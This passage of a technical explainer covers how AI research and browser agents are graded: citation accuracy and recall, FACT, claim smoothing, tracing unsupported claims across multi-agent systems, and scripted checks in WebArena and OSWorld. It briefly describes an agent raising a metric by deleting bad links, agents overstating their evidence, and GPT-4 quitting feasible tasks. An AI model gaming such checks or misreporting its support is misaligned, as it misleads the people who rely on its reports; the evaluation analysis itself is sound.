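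Judges' error rates on the entailment test depend heavily on the material. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 judged 160 items that people had already labelled. Their accuracy was 93% and 88% respectively on the AttributedQA dataset, but only 58% and 63% on ExpertQA. Each dataset supplied just 40 items, so the individual figures are rough, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.832) but only moderately with the people (kappa about 0.47), so agreement between two judges is weak evidence that either is right.

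Some of the disagreement between judge models and annotators is about how strict to be. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judge models agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with another on 80% to 90%. The two annotators labelled different claims, which may explain part of the difference. But GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly.

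### Citation accuracy and citation recall

Two measures cover most of what evaluators report:

- citation accuracy = claim–citation pairs in which the source supports the claim / all claim–citation pairs
- citation recall = claims with a supporting citation / all claims that need support

Suppose the returns report contains 10 factual sentences. Eight have one citation each, and the cited page supports the sentence in six of those eight. Citation accuracy is 6/8, or 75%, and citation recall is 6/10, or 60%.

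An agent can raise its accuracy without improving its evidence. If it deletes the two bad links but keeps the sentences they were attached to, accuracy rises to 6/6, or 100%, while recall stays at 60%. If it also deletes those two sentences, recall rises to 6/8, or 75%. Recall is the more useful measure for a manager who wants to know how much of the report has a source.

The names of these measures vary, and "precision" can be misleading. Zhu and colleagues' precision score tests only whether the cited text contains some key information relevant to the claim, and uncited claims get full marks because they introduce no irrelevant citation. If the two unsupported sentences in the example cite relevant text, precision is 100%. Their recall score is stricter, and here it equals the 60% above. Each claim's combined score is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, so a claim with zero recall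 scores zero even if its citation is relevant. The average combined score for the example is again 60%.

### How FACT grades a research report

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, introduced a method called FACT along with 100 research tasks that specialists wrote in 22 fields. It works as follows:

1. A judge model extracts the statements in the report that have a citation, each with the address of the cited page.
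2. If several statements give the same fact and cite the same page, the judge keeps one.
3. A program downloads the text of each page at the time of grading.
4. The judge decides whether the text gives enough evidence for the statement, with only two possible verdicts.

For each task, citation accuracy is the number of supported pairs divided by the total number of pairs, or zero if the report has no citations. Overall citation accuracy is the average across tasks. A second measure, effective citations, is the total number of supported pairs across all tasks divided by the number of tasks.

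FACT averages accuracy by task, so a report with few citations counts as much as one with many. If one report has a single citation, which is good, and another has 20, of which 10 are good, FACT gives an accuracy of (100% + 50%) / 2 = 75%. This is the average accuracy of a report. The chance that a citation picked at random is good is lower, at 11 in 21, or 52%.

FACT does not measure recall. It would give the 10-sentence report an accuracy of 75% and six effective citations, and the two uncited sentences would affect neither number. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes another benchmark, ReportBench, that does check uncited statements, comparing them against the web.

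Du and colleagues compared their judge with people on 100 pairs, each containing a statement and a page. The judge agreed with 96% of the human verdicts of "support" and 92% of the human verdicts of "not support". At these rates, a true accuracy of 80% would be measured as 0.96 × 80% + 0.08 × 20%, or about 78%, so the judge's mistakes would hardly affect the score. But the pairs were given in advance, so the comparison doesn't test whether the judge extracted every statement or matched each one with the right page.

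Some citations link to pages that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited URLs are fabricated and notes that methods like FACT assume the page exists. Suppose a report has 100 citations, 10 of them fabricated, and 72 of the other 90 pages support their claims. A grader that skips pages it can't load would give the report a score of 80% (72 of 90), even though only 72% of all its citations support their claims.

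### Good links and missing facts

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how far a working link is from a supported claim. In May 2026, they reported three checks on the citations of 14 models that had searched the web and written reports. The first check tests whether the link loads, the second whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and the third whether the page supports the facts in it. These are the results for seven of the models:

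| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

All 11 models that Onweller and colleagues class as frontier models had more than 94% working links and more than 80% relevant pages, but their factual support ranged from 39% to 77%. The paper calls this third measure factual accuracy, though it measures support, because a claim fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge uncertain. The true claim about EU law would therefore fail, and the outdated 60-day limit would pass.

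They then varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. The figures below are the percentages of claims that passed the third check:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that more searching overloads the models with information and makes their citations less accurate. That may be true, but their procedure could produce the same pattern in at least two other ways.

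The first possibility is that the judge saw only part of each page when checking facts. For the relevance check, the page was cut to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. The paper gives no limit for the fact check and doesn't clearly state that it used the whole page. If the same limit applied, a figure on the tenth page of a long document would count as missing, even though the opening would be enough to show that the document was relevant. An agent that searches longer may also find more long documents, and its score would then fall even if every citation were correct.

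The second is how they paired claims with citations. When a citation came at the end of a passage, they applied it to all the preceding sentences that had no citation. In a five-sentence paragraph, the link at the end might support only the last sentence. If the writer meant it for that sentence alone, citation accuracy is 100%, but this method gives 20%. The other four sentences would probably still pass the relevance check because they are about the same subject. If more searching leads to longer paragraphs with fewer links per sentence, the fact-check score falls while relevance stays high. But a reader might also take the link to cover the whole paragraph and be misled.

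The amount of data is unclear as well. Onweller and colleagues report using 130 questions, but the success rates they give, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, can't come from 130 questions, though they would fit 30. They give no counts for the depth test, where the two starting figures, 78.6% and 80.0%, could come from as few as 14 and 5 claims. In the main comparison, where the frontier models made 73 to 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, which is higher than any of its depth-test scores from 10 calls upwards, so something other than the number of calls must affect the result. The researchers calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 verdicts, but give no rate of agreement.

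The gap between relevance and support appears in every model, and it is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it. The explanation for the decline with more searching is much less certain. To test it, someone could regrade the same reports using complete pages, applying each citation once to the whole passage and once only to the nearest sentence.

### When a different source supports the claim

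Amani and colleagues (September 2026) collected conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also sent 1,000 prompts to models from the same four companies. They split the answers into claims and tested each claim against the citation that followed it. If that citation didn't support the claim, they tried the other citations in the answer, then the search results that the agent had received but not cited.

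The adjacent citation supported only 30% to 46% of grounded claims, though it is not entirely clear from the description whether these percentages refer to grounded claims or to all claims. Uncited search results supported 14% to 53% of all claims, depending on the platform and setting. Roughly 15% to 20% of all claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved. The 53% is probably from Grok, which cited fewer than 2% of its search results in the donated conversations.

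A grader that checks claims only against adjacent citations would therefore reject many claims for which the agent did have evidence. That is fair from the point of view of a reader trying to verify a claim, since the link beside it doesn't help, but it misleads a developer who wants to know whether the model makes things up. A grader should report misplaced links and invented facts separately, because they need different fixes.

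In the same study, a judge with web access rated the factual accuracy of claims from 1 to 5. On ChatGPT, claims that the adjacent citation supported averaged 3.47, and those with no support averaged 2.84. The gap was smaller on DeepSeek, at 4.17 against 3.92. Supported claims are more likely to be true, but these averages don't rule out many false claims with support or many true claims without it.

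There is little evidence that the judges could recognise support. Three annotators labelled 30 examples, and the judge agreed with their majority verdict on 93%. The annotators agreed with each other 78% of the time, but their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.167. These figures imply about 74% agreement by chance, which happens when a large majority of the labels are the same. If most of the 30 claims had support, a judge that always answered "supported" could have done almost as well. Amani and colleagues also used a different judge model for each platform, to avoid sending one company's conversations to another, so some differences between platforms may come from the judges.

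### Evidence from several sources

All of these checks test a claim against one source at a time. Two studies from October 2026 examine how an agent uses its sources together.

Zhao and colleagues start with four invented runs that all give the correct answer, 1945, to a question. One cites two independent sources. Another cites three pages that all copy the same original. In the third, the agent retrieves a page that gives a different year and ignores it, and in the fourth, it cites the conflicting page as support. A grader that checks only the answer passes all four.

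Their method reads the question, the retrieved pages, the answer and its citations, and asks up to six questions in order:

1. Does the main claim cite an existing, relevant document?
2. Do at least two cited sources support it?
3. Do those sources go back to at least two independent origins?
4. If the sources conflict, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. If they agree, does the answer stay within what they show? If they conflict, does it attribute each position to its source?
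6. In a conflict, does the answer weigh the sources' authority, date and internal consistency?

The grader stops at the first failure, and the number of that question becomes the run's score. A run that passes everything gets 7. Zhao and colleagues applied this to 256 runs of Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had already passed a check of the final answer:

| Result | Runs | Share |
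|---|---|---|
| No valid citation | 23 | 9.0% |
| Only one supporting source | 4 | 1.6% |
| Sources share one origin | 85 | 33.2% |
| Missed a conflict between sources | 32 | 12.5% |
| Failed at question 5 or 6 | 27 | 10.5% |
| Passed everything | 85 | 33.2% |

Two thirds of the runs with correct answers therefore failed somewhere. The most common fault was treating several pages that repeated the same source as independent confirmation. Ten news articles based on one press release are no better evidence than the press release, but FACT would count them as ten effective citations if each had its own link.

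This scale suits questions on which independent sources exist and might disagree. It can score a good answer too low on other questions. For example, the lamp shop's current policy is the best source for its returns period, but an agent that cites only that policy would get a 2. The score also depends on what the search returned. If every page the agent found goes back to the same press release, an honest answer can't score above 3.

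Checking whether sources support an answer is also difficult to automate. To compare judges, Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,160 runs by rewriting answers and adding documents where necessary. Models without special training gave exactly the right score on 22% to 87% of the runs. A small, 4-billion-parameter model reached 84% after training on this task. Human experts had removed 332 candidate runs because they disagreed with the verdicts of the models that had checked them, so judges may do worse in ordinary use, where ambiguous cases remain. The experts also removed 226 very easy runs, which made the benchmark harder.

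*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies claims that have some support but are stronger than the evidence as a whole justifies, which it calls smoothing. In one example, an agent wrote that three techniques, used together, keep very large models fast. Its sources showed that each technique can save computation in some settings, but none tested the three together. A grader that split the sentence into three claims could find support for each and pass them all.

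Singha Roy and colleagues evaluate only the main conclusions of a report. One agent searches the cited documents for evidence supporting a conclusion, and another searches for limits and counterexamples. A model groups the findings by topic, and a judge scores the conclusion for smoothing from 1 (none) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, 85% to 93% of the conclusions from Gemini Deep Research scored 3 or more, compared with 25% to 27% of those from GPT Sol 5.6.

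These percentages are probably too high. When the judge gave a conclusion 3 or more, a human annotator did the same in only 62% of cases. Two annotators gave the same score to 58% of conclusions, so people also find it hard to decide where the boundary is. The ranking of systems is more believable than the percentages because the gap between Gemini and Sol is wide.

The results also bear on whether agents make more mistakes when they have too much information. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, with a correlation of 0.37, but within a single system, reports with more documents were hardly any worse (0.03). The difference between systems may therefore come from how they write rather than how much they read. However, smoothing differs from the missing support that Onweller and colleagues measured.

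Smoothing also exposes a weakness in the second step of the check. Zhu and colleagues exempt summaries of claims that already have citations, but a summary is where an agent is likely to turn several cautious findings into one confident conclusion. It would be safer to exempt a summary only if it adds nothing to the claims before it.

### Saving what the agent saw

Most of these methods download the cited page when the grading takes place. That page may not be what the agent read.

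Web pages change and disappear. Amani and colleagues checked 159,580 links that ChatGPT had taken from its search results and cited, and about 14% did not load normally. They labelled 3,190 of them hallucinated because the server returned a "not found" error and a public web archive had no copy. But these addresses came from the search engine, so many of them probably did lead to a page at the time. Copies saved then would have shown which ones did.

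The agent may also have seen much less than the full page. In one set of reports that Singha Roy and colleagues examined, GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Luna worked mainly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 100 words. If a snippet ends before the relevant figure and the agent guesses it correctly, a grader that downloads the full page will find the figure and pass the claim.

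When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the two models the full text of the documents they had cited and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of conclusions with a score of 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone had nearly as large an effect.

The harness should therefore save the exact text that it passed to the model, after any shortening, with the address and the time. A grader can then test each claim twice:

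| Saved text supports the claim | Current page supports the claim | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent had evidence and a reader can verify it |
| Yes | No | The page has changed, disappeared or failed to load |
| No | Yes | The agent relied on memory or guessed, or the page changed later |
| No | No | The claim has no support in this source |

Readers care most about the second column, while developers care most about the first. A grader that has only the current page can't distinguish the first row from the third.

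Some systems are designed to avoid this problem. In Zhu and colleagues' system, the agent cites the identifiers of passages it has retrieved, and the harness stores those passages. A program can check that each identifier is real, and the judge receives the same text as the agent did. Readers can't access the stored passages, so the report also needs ordinary links for them.

### An agent's claims about its own tool results

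The same check works when the sources are tool results and not web pages. The final answer in the lamp task contains three claims, and the trace already holds the text that should support them:

| Claim to the customer | Evidence in the trace | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $80 is going back | Line 4: a refund call for $80, with the result "refund created" | Supported |
| It will go to the original card | Line 3: the returns policy | Supported |
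| It should arrive within 5 working days | Line 3: the returns policy | Supported |

The answer has no citations, so the grader has to find the relevant result itself. As when it grades a step, it should search only the part of the trace before the claim. (Which step first introduced a false claim is a separate question.)

Code can do some of this work, such as checking that every amount in the answer appears in an earlier result. But this check would wrongly fail an agent that issues refunds of $80 and $25 and correctly tells the customer to expect $105, because that total appears nowhere in the trace. It could also pass an unsupported "5" that matches part of an order number. A judge should make the final decision when the answer depends on arithmetic or on what a number refers to.

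An agent's claim that it took an action is supported only if the trace contains both the tool call and a successful result. If `issue_refund` returns an error and the agent writes that the money is on its way, the error contradicts the claim, even though the agent made the right call. If the agent also says it emailed a receipt, but the trace contains no call that sends email, that claim has no support.

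A tool can also report something that didn't happen. The simulated patient-record system, for example, confirms changes it never makes. If an agent repeats the confirmation, its claim is grounded but false, like the one about the rival's 60-day limit. A groundedness check should pass the claim because the agent had no reason to doubt the result. Only a check of the database will show that the record is unchanged.

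Claims that something doesn't exist are harder to support. Suppose the agent has looked up only order 7731 and tells the customer, "You have no other orders to return." Nothing in the trace supports or contradicts this. To support it, the trace would need to include a search that returned a complete list of the customer's orders. If the tool returns only the first 10 orders, a search can look complete when it isn't, and the grader needs to know about the limit to notice.

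## Where in a run an unsupported claim arose

A check on a finished research report can show that a cited page doesn't support a claim, but not how the fault arose. Suppose the lamp shop's report on other shops includes the claim that a rival pays the postage on returns, with a link to a page that doesn't mention postage. The agent that wrote the report may have invented the claim, copied it from another agent's notes, or attached the wrong link when the notes had the right one. Each fault needs a different repair, but the sentence in the report looks the same in all three cases.

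Many research systems divide the work among several agents. An orchestrator assigns the work, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher combines the results into notes, and the orchestrator writes the report. Each agent works from text that another program has already shortened, so a claim can change or lose its citation at every handover.

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) took claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts and passed each one through a chain of five small models, with each model summarising the text for the next. When the same model did all five steps, 62.7% of the claims still had their original meaning at the end. With five different models, only 31.3% did. Attaching a record of each claim's source, evidence and support status raised these figures to 97.0% and 95.7%. The record added no support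 for the claims, but it let later agents identify them as unsupported. Much of the loss in the mixed chain occurred at one model, Mistral 7B, where the share of claims that kept their original meaning fell from 79.3% to 41.6%, so the 31.3% may be a poor guide to other combinations of models.

### Testing each component against its own inputs

One way to find where an unsupported claim arose is to give a judge the whole trace and ask which step caused it. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models this way. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the right step in 41.1% of the runs that contained a hallucination. GPT-5 improved from 32.7% to 42.7% when it read the trace one step at a time, but this used more than three times as many tokens. The test was harder than ordinary use because it excluded runs on which four judge models had all agreed. People also found the task difficult,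 and at first agreed on the step in only 77.9% of cases.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, gave the judge a smaller question. Their method, published in August 2026, compares a sentence only with the text that the component received before writing it. A judge, GPT-5 mini, does most of the work:

1. It copies every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence. A program confirms that the copies are exact, and an entailment test confirms that together they support the whole sentence. If the inputs don't fully support it, the verdict is hallucination.
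2. It works out which citations belong to each passage.
3. The method removes the passages that have no citation and repeats the entailment test. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the verdict is reliance on uncited input.
4. The judge identifies the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the verdict is uncited output.
5. The method keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence, and tests once more. If these don't support the sentence, the verdict is insufficient citations. Otherwise the sentence is correct.

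Suppose the orchestrator writes, "The rival accepts returns for 60 days and pays the postage," and cites the rival's returns page. One of its notes gives the 60-day limit and cites the same page. Another says the rival pays the postage and cites the rival's delivery page. Step 1 finds both notes, which together support the sentence. Step 2 matches each note with its page, and step 3 removes nothing because both have citations. Step 4 finds the sentence's only link, which is to the returns page. Step 5 drops the postage note because the sentence doesn't cite the delivery page, and the remaining note supports only half of the sentence. The verdict is insufficient citations, and the repair is to add a link to the delivery page.

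Small changes to the example produce the other three verdicts:

| Change | Verdict |
|---|---|
| No note mentions postage | Hallucination |
| The postage note has no citation | Reliance on uncited input |
| Both notes have citations, but the sentence has none | Uncited output |

The method stops at the first failure, so each sentence gets one label even if it has several faults. Step 5 can also be too strict. If the note about the 60-day limit cites both the returns page and a news article that repeats the limit, and the orchestrator keeps only the returns page, the method discards the note. It may then report insufficient citations even though the returns page states the limit.

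Hirsch and colleagues trace faults in a finished report by starting with the sentences that fail an ordinary citation recall test, which checks whether the cited pages support them. They run the five steps on the orchestrator first. If it passes, they use the supporting passages to identify which component supplied the text, then test that component. They stop when they find a fault or reach an original page. They use the text of the original pages saved in the trace.

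### Mistakes in three research systems

Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, on 20 tasks from *DeepResearch Bench*. They sampled up to 10 sentences per component for each task, which gave between 110 and 200 samples per component. The table shows the share with a mistake:

| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
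| Searcher, word-for-word extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | None | None |
| Reporter, which drafts the report | None | 61.6% | None |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The 0.9% is one sentence out of 110. MS-Agent's searcher summarises one page at a time, while AI-Q's combines up to three, which may explain much of the gap between them. The model matters as well. TrajectoryKit also summarises single pages, but it uses a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, for every role. Its orchestrator often invented a statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the model and the role separately.

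Of the errors traced in AI-Q's finished reports, 200 (84.7%) were attributed to the orchestrator and 35 to the researcher. The researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator, but much of what it writes never reaches the report, so its mistakes often don't affect the reader.

About 30% of the errors attributed to AI-Q's orchestrator were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. In MS-Agent, 99% were citation errors. Some occurred because the report cited the system's internal notes by number instead of the source web pages. Readers can't open those notes, but a program could replace most of the numbers with links.

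### Faults that hide earlier faults

The method assumes that a component's inputs are sound, and it works well when a false claim passes unchanged from one component to the next. In one AI-Q run, a search summary stated that a new US Space Force office would share tracking data with NASA, which none of the summarised pages supported. The researcher repeated the part about putting the data into shared databases and added links, and the orchestrator then repeated that part. Both passed their own tests, and the trace led back to the search summary.

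The researcher had also received extracts from the pages, though, and might have noticed the discrepancy. The method doesn't require this, because it counts a claim as supported if any one passage supports it, even if the others don't. A researcher that compared the summary with the pages and dropped the claim would score no better than one that copied it.

A bigger problem for the 84.7% figure is that the method traces back from the report and stops at the first fault it finds. Suppose the researcher invents the claim about postage and cites the returns page, and the orchestrator repeats the claim without a citation. The method attributes the error to the orchestrator's uncited output and never checks the researcher. Restoring the citation wouldn't fix the error, because the returns page doesn't support the claim. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the orchestrator made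 the last mistake, and some of those errors may have begun earlier. The method already has the supporting passages it would need to continue tracing, except after a hallucination verdict.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, looked for the earliest mistake instead. They checked the claims and planned steps throughout each run and linked each error to any earlier one it followed from. In Gemini's and OpenAI's research agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. This is compatible with the results for AI-Q, because the figure counts only errors that led to others, and early errors have more time to do so. But a link between two similar claims doesn't prove that the first caused the second. Planned steps built on an earlier false claim were rare, at no more than 1.8% of steps in any system.

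Correcting the suspected claim and rerunning the agent from that point tests more directly whether the claim caused the failure. Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing the Cascade* for 141 failed runs on questions about proteins. They kept everything before the false claim, replaced the claim with a correct one and let the agent continue. It then reached the right answer in 65 cases (46.1%). Some of those runs might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, so the result should be compared with reruns from the same point without the correction. The method also requires a known correct answer, which most research reports don't have.

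### Fifty sentences checked by people

To validate their judge, Hirsch and colleagues had two people label each of 50 sentences, with a third settling disagreements. The judge gave the same label as the people for 76% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. This is fairly close to the agreement between the two annotators, who had a kappa of 0.71 before the third stepped in.

With only 50 sentences, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. The annotators chose among six labels, so there were about eight sentences per label on average, too few to show how reliable each label is. The split between hallucinations and citation errors is therefore uncertain too.

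All the sentences also came from AI-Q's final reports, so people checked the judge on the work of only one orchestrator. People did not check the judge's results for MS-Agent's summaries (0.9%) or TrajectoryKit's orchestrator (92.5%). Under their instructions, the annotators didn't need to open the cited pages. Their labels test whether the judge applies the method's rules as a person would, but not whether those rules find the true origin of an error.

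The attribution to the orchestrator should hold despite some labelling mistakes. If the judge confuses uncited output with insufficient citations, the search still attributes the error to the orchestrator. But if the judge wrongly finds a fault in a sound sentence, the search stops too early, and if it misses a fault, the search moves on to the wrong component. Attributing an error to the researcher takes at least two correct verdicts, one on each component. If each verdict were right 76% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be right only 58% of the time.

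### Two repairs to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues used their results to choose two changes, which they tested separately on 50 tasks. The first replaced the researcher's notes with word-for-word extracts from the pages the notes cited. The second told the orchestrator not to use information without citations. The ± figures are standard errors:

| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
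| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 |
| New instruction | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 |

Recall rose by about five points in both cases, and a separate score for report quality hardly changed. But if the three sets of results were independent, each gain in recall would have a standard error of at least five points, so chance could explain it. All three versions ran on the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might show more clearly whether the gains are real.

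When the errors were traced again under the new instruction, uncited output had fallen from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors of all kinds had fallen only from 70% to 60%. The other two kinds, incomplete citations and citations that rested on notes without sources, must therefore have grown from about 22% to 47% of the total. Their number may not have risen, since these are shares, but many of the remaining citations evidently had one of these two faults.

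### Scoring the whole search

*TRACE* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a score for a research agent's entire run. It is a different method from the TRACE of Kim and colleagues, which judges tool-using agents with an evidence bank. Its set of 650 tasks, *DeepResearch-Bench*, is also different from the *DeepResearch Bench* that Hirsch and colleagues used.

A run with a wrong final answer scores zero. Otherwise:

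score = √(efficiency × (grounding + recovery) / 2)

The efficiency score falls as the agent's steps use more resources, and it falls further when consecutive steps bring the agent no closer to the answer. The recovery score depends on how quickly the agent returns to useful material after encountering misleading information. These two scores cover the whole search, while the grounding score covers only the claims in the final answer. Grounding is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the cited evidence supports each claim, so one unsupported claim lowers it sharply.

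Suppose an answer makes four claims, three with a 0.95 probability of being supported and one with a probability of 0.05. Its grounding score is 0.46, compared with 0.95 if all four claims had a probability of 0.95. With an efficiency of 0.8 and a recovery of 0.82, the final score falls only from 0.84 to 0.71, because the formula averages grounding with recovery. A correct answer with a grounding of zero would still score 0.57. None of these scores shows which component introduced the unsupported claim.

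The efficiency score can also discourage good research. A step counts as progress only if its result is more similar to the correct answer than anything the agent found before. A second, independent source that confirms the first may therefore not count as progress, even though Zhao and colleagues' evidence scale requires such a source.

Chen and colleagues use the score to argue that the most accurate agent isn't always the best. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 65.8% of tasks correctly but had an average score of 0.65, while AgentFounder-30B answered 60.1% correctly and averaged 0.81. These averages don't fit the formula if wrong answers score zero, because an agent that is right 60.1% of the time can't average more than about 0.60 unless many of its runs score above 1, which is unlikely given its average efficiency of 0.88. The published averages probably cover correct answers only. If so, counting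 wrong answers as zero would give AgentFounder 0.49 and DeepSeek 0.43, so AgentFounder would still lead, but by 0.06 instead of 0.16.

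## Whether a browser or desktop agent succeeded

Many agents use a web page or desktop as a person does, by looking at it and then clicking, typing and scrolling, instead of calling a set of named functions. Their tool calls reveal little about what happened. For example, `click(300, 540)` doesn't show whether the click landed on "Buy" or "Cancel", so the grader has to find other evidence.

Suppose a customer asks a browser agent to buy one lamp from the shop's website, and the run ends on a confirmation page. A grader can look for the purchase in five places, and each can mislead it:

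| Evidence | What the grader finds | What may really have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the last page | `/checkout/success` | The site opened this page before the payment provider replied, and the payment then failed, so there is no order |
| Page structure | The text "Thank you for your order" | Every checkout page contains this text but hides it until a purchase goes through |
| Screenshots | A confirmation page with a picture of the lamp | The agent bought two lamps, and the quantity is below the visible part of the page |
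| Application state | One order for the lamp in the shop's database | The customer placed that order last week |
| Live environment | No lamp in the customer's order history | The agent bought the lamp, but the shop cancelled the order an hour later because it had run out |

Page structure means either the Document Object Model (DOM), which is the tree of elements a browser builds from a page's code, or the accessibility tree, a shorter version that lists each element's role, text and properties. A grader reads the live environment by opening the website or desktop after the run and inspecting it. Some grading errors are easy to prevent. For example, comparing the orders with a copy saved before the run would show that a purchase from last week was already there. Database checks on tool-calling agents use the same kind of comparison.

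### Scripted checks in WebArena and OSWorld

The usual way of grading these agents goes back to two benchmarks that attach a small program to every task. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built working copies of an online shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store's management system, and wrote 812 tasks for them. Running their own copies let them reset the sites after each run and avoid changing content and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. Earlier tests often compared an agent's actions with a recorded sequence. WebArena's programs check the result, so the agent can take any route:

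| Task | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| Name the customer with the most cancellations | The answer is exactly "Samantha Jones" |
| Find the name and email address that go with a phone number | The answer contains both |
| Compare walking and driving times between two places | A language model decides whether the answer means 2 hours 58 minutes and 21 minutes |
| Open the merge requests assigned to me | The final address is exactly that of the filtered list |
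| Post to ask "whether I need a car in NYC" | The newest post is in the "nyc" forum and contains "a car in NYC" |

For the last task, the program finds the newest post, opens it and extracts its text. Like τ²-Bench's search for required text, this check is crude and would accept a post that read "I sold a car in NYC".

WebArena also includes impossible tasks, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish, where the correct response is to say that the task can't be done. An agent that gives up easily scores well on these tasks. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Removing that instruction raised its score on feasible tasks from 8.6% to 13.0% and lowered its score on impossible ones from 77.8% to 44.4%.

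*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended scripted checks to whole desktops, with 369 tasks in programs such as a spreadsheet, an email client and an image editor. Each task starts from a saved copy of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the harness can restore. When the agent stops, a script may first tidy up, for instance by saving an open file. One function then collects the evidence and another evaluates it. For example, to check whether an agent deleted Amazon's cookies, the script reads the browser's cookie store. Tidying up can change the verdict, because an agent that didn't save its work will pass if the script saves the document before reading it.

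OSWorld needed 134 different evaluation functions, and the scripts still contain mistakes. Later releases of both benchmarks correct some of these mistakes. For example, *WebArena-Verified* has audited tasks and reference answers and uses only deterministic checks, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026).

### How often the scripts are wrong

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) provided the first broad measurement. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks, including WebArena. Measured against the experts' labels, the benchmarks' own scripts had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%, so they rejected 44% of the runs the experts had labelled successful. A second expert also labelled one model's WebArena runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

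In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues examined 150 runs that scripts had marked as failures, taken from five benchmarks. They sorted each run into one of four groups: a real failure, a success that the script had rejected, a broken task that no agent could have completed, or unclear.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Rejected successes | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
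|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All five | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The causes of misleading results differ between benchmarks. WebArena marked an agent's answer wrong even though it correctly listed the five posts recommending a single book. AssistantBench uses the open web, where one agent encountered a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. An OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. WorkArena's scripts, which read specific records and fields in a business application, made no detectable mistakes in 24 runs, but with so few runs the true error rate could still be above 10%.

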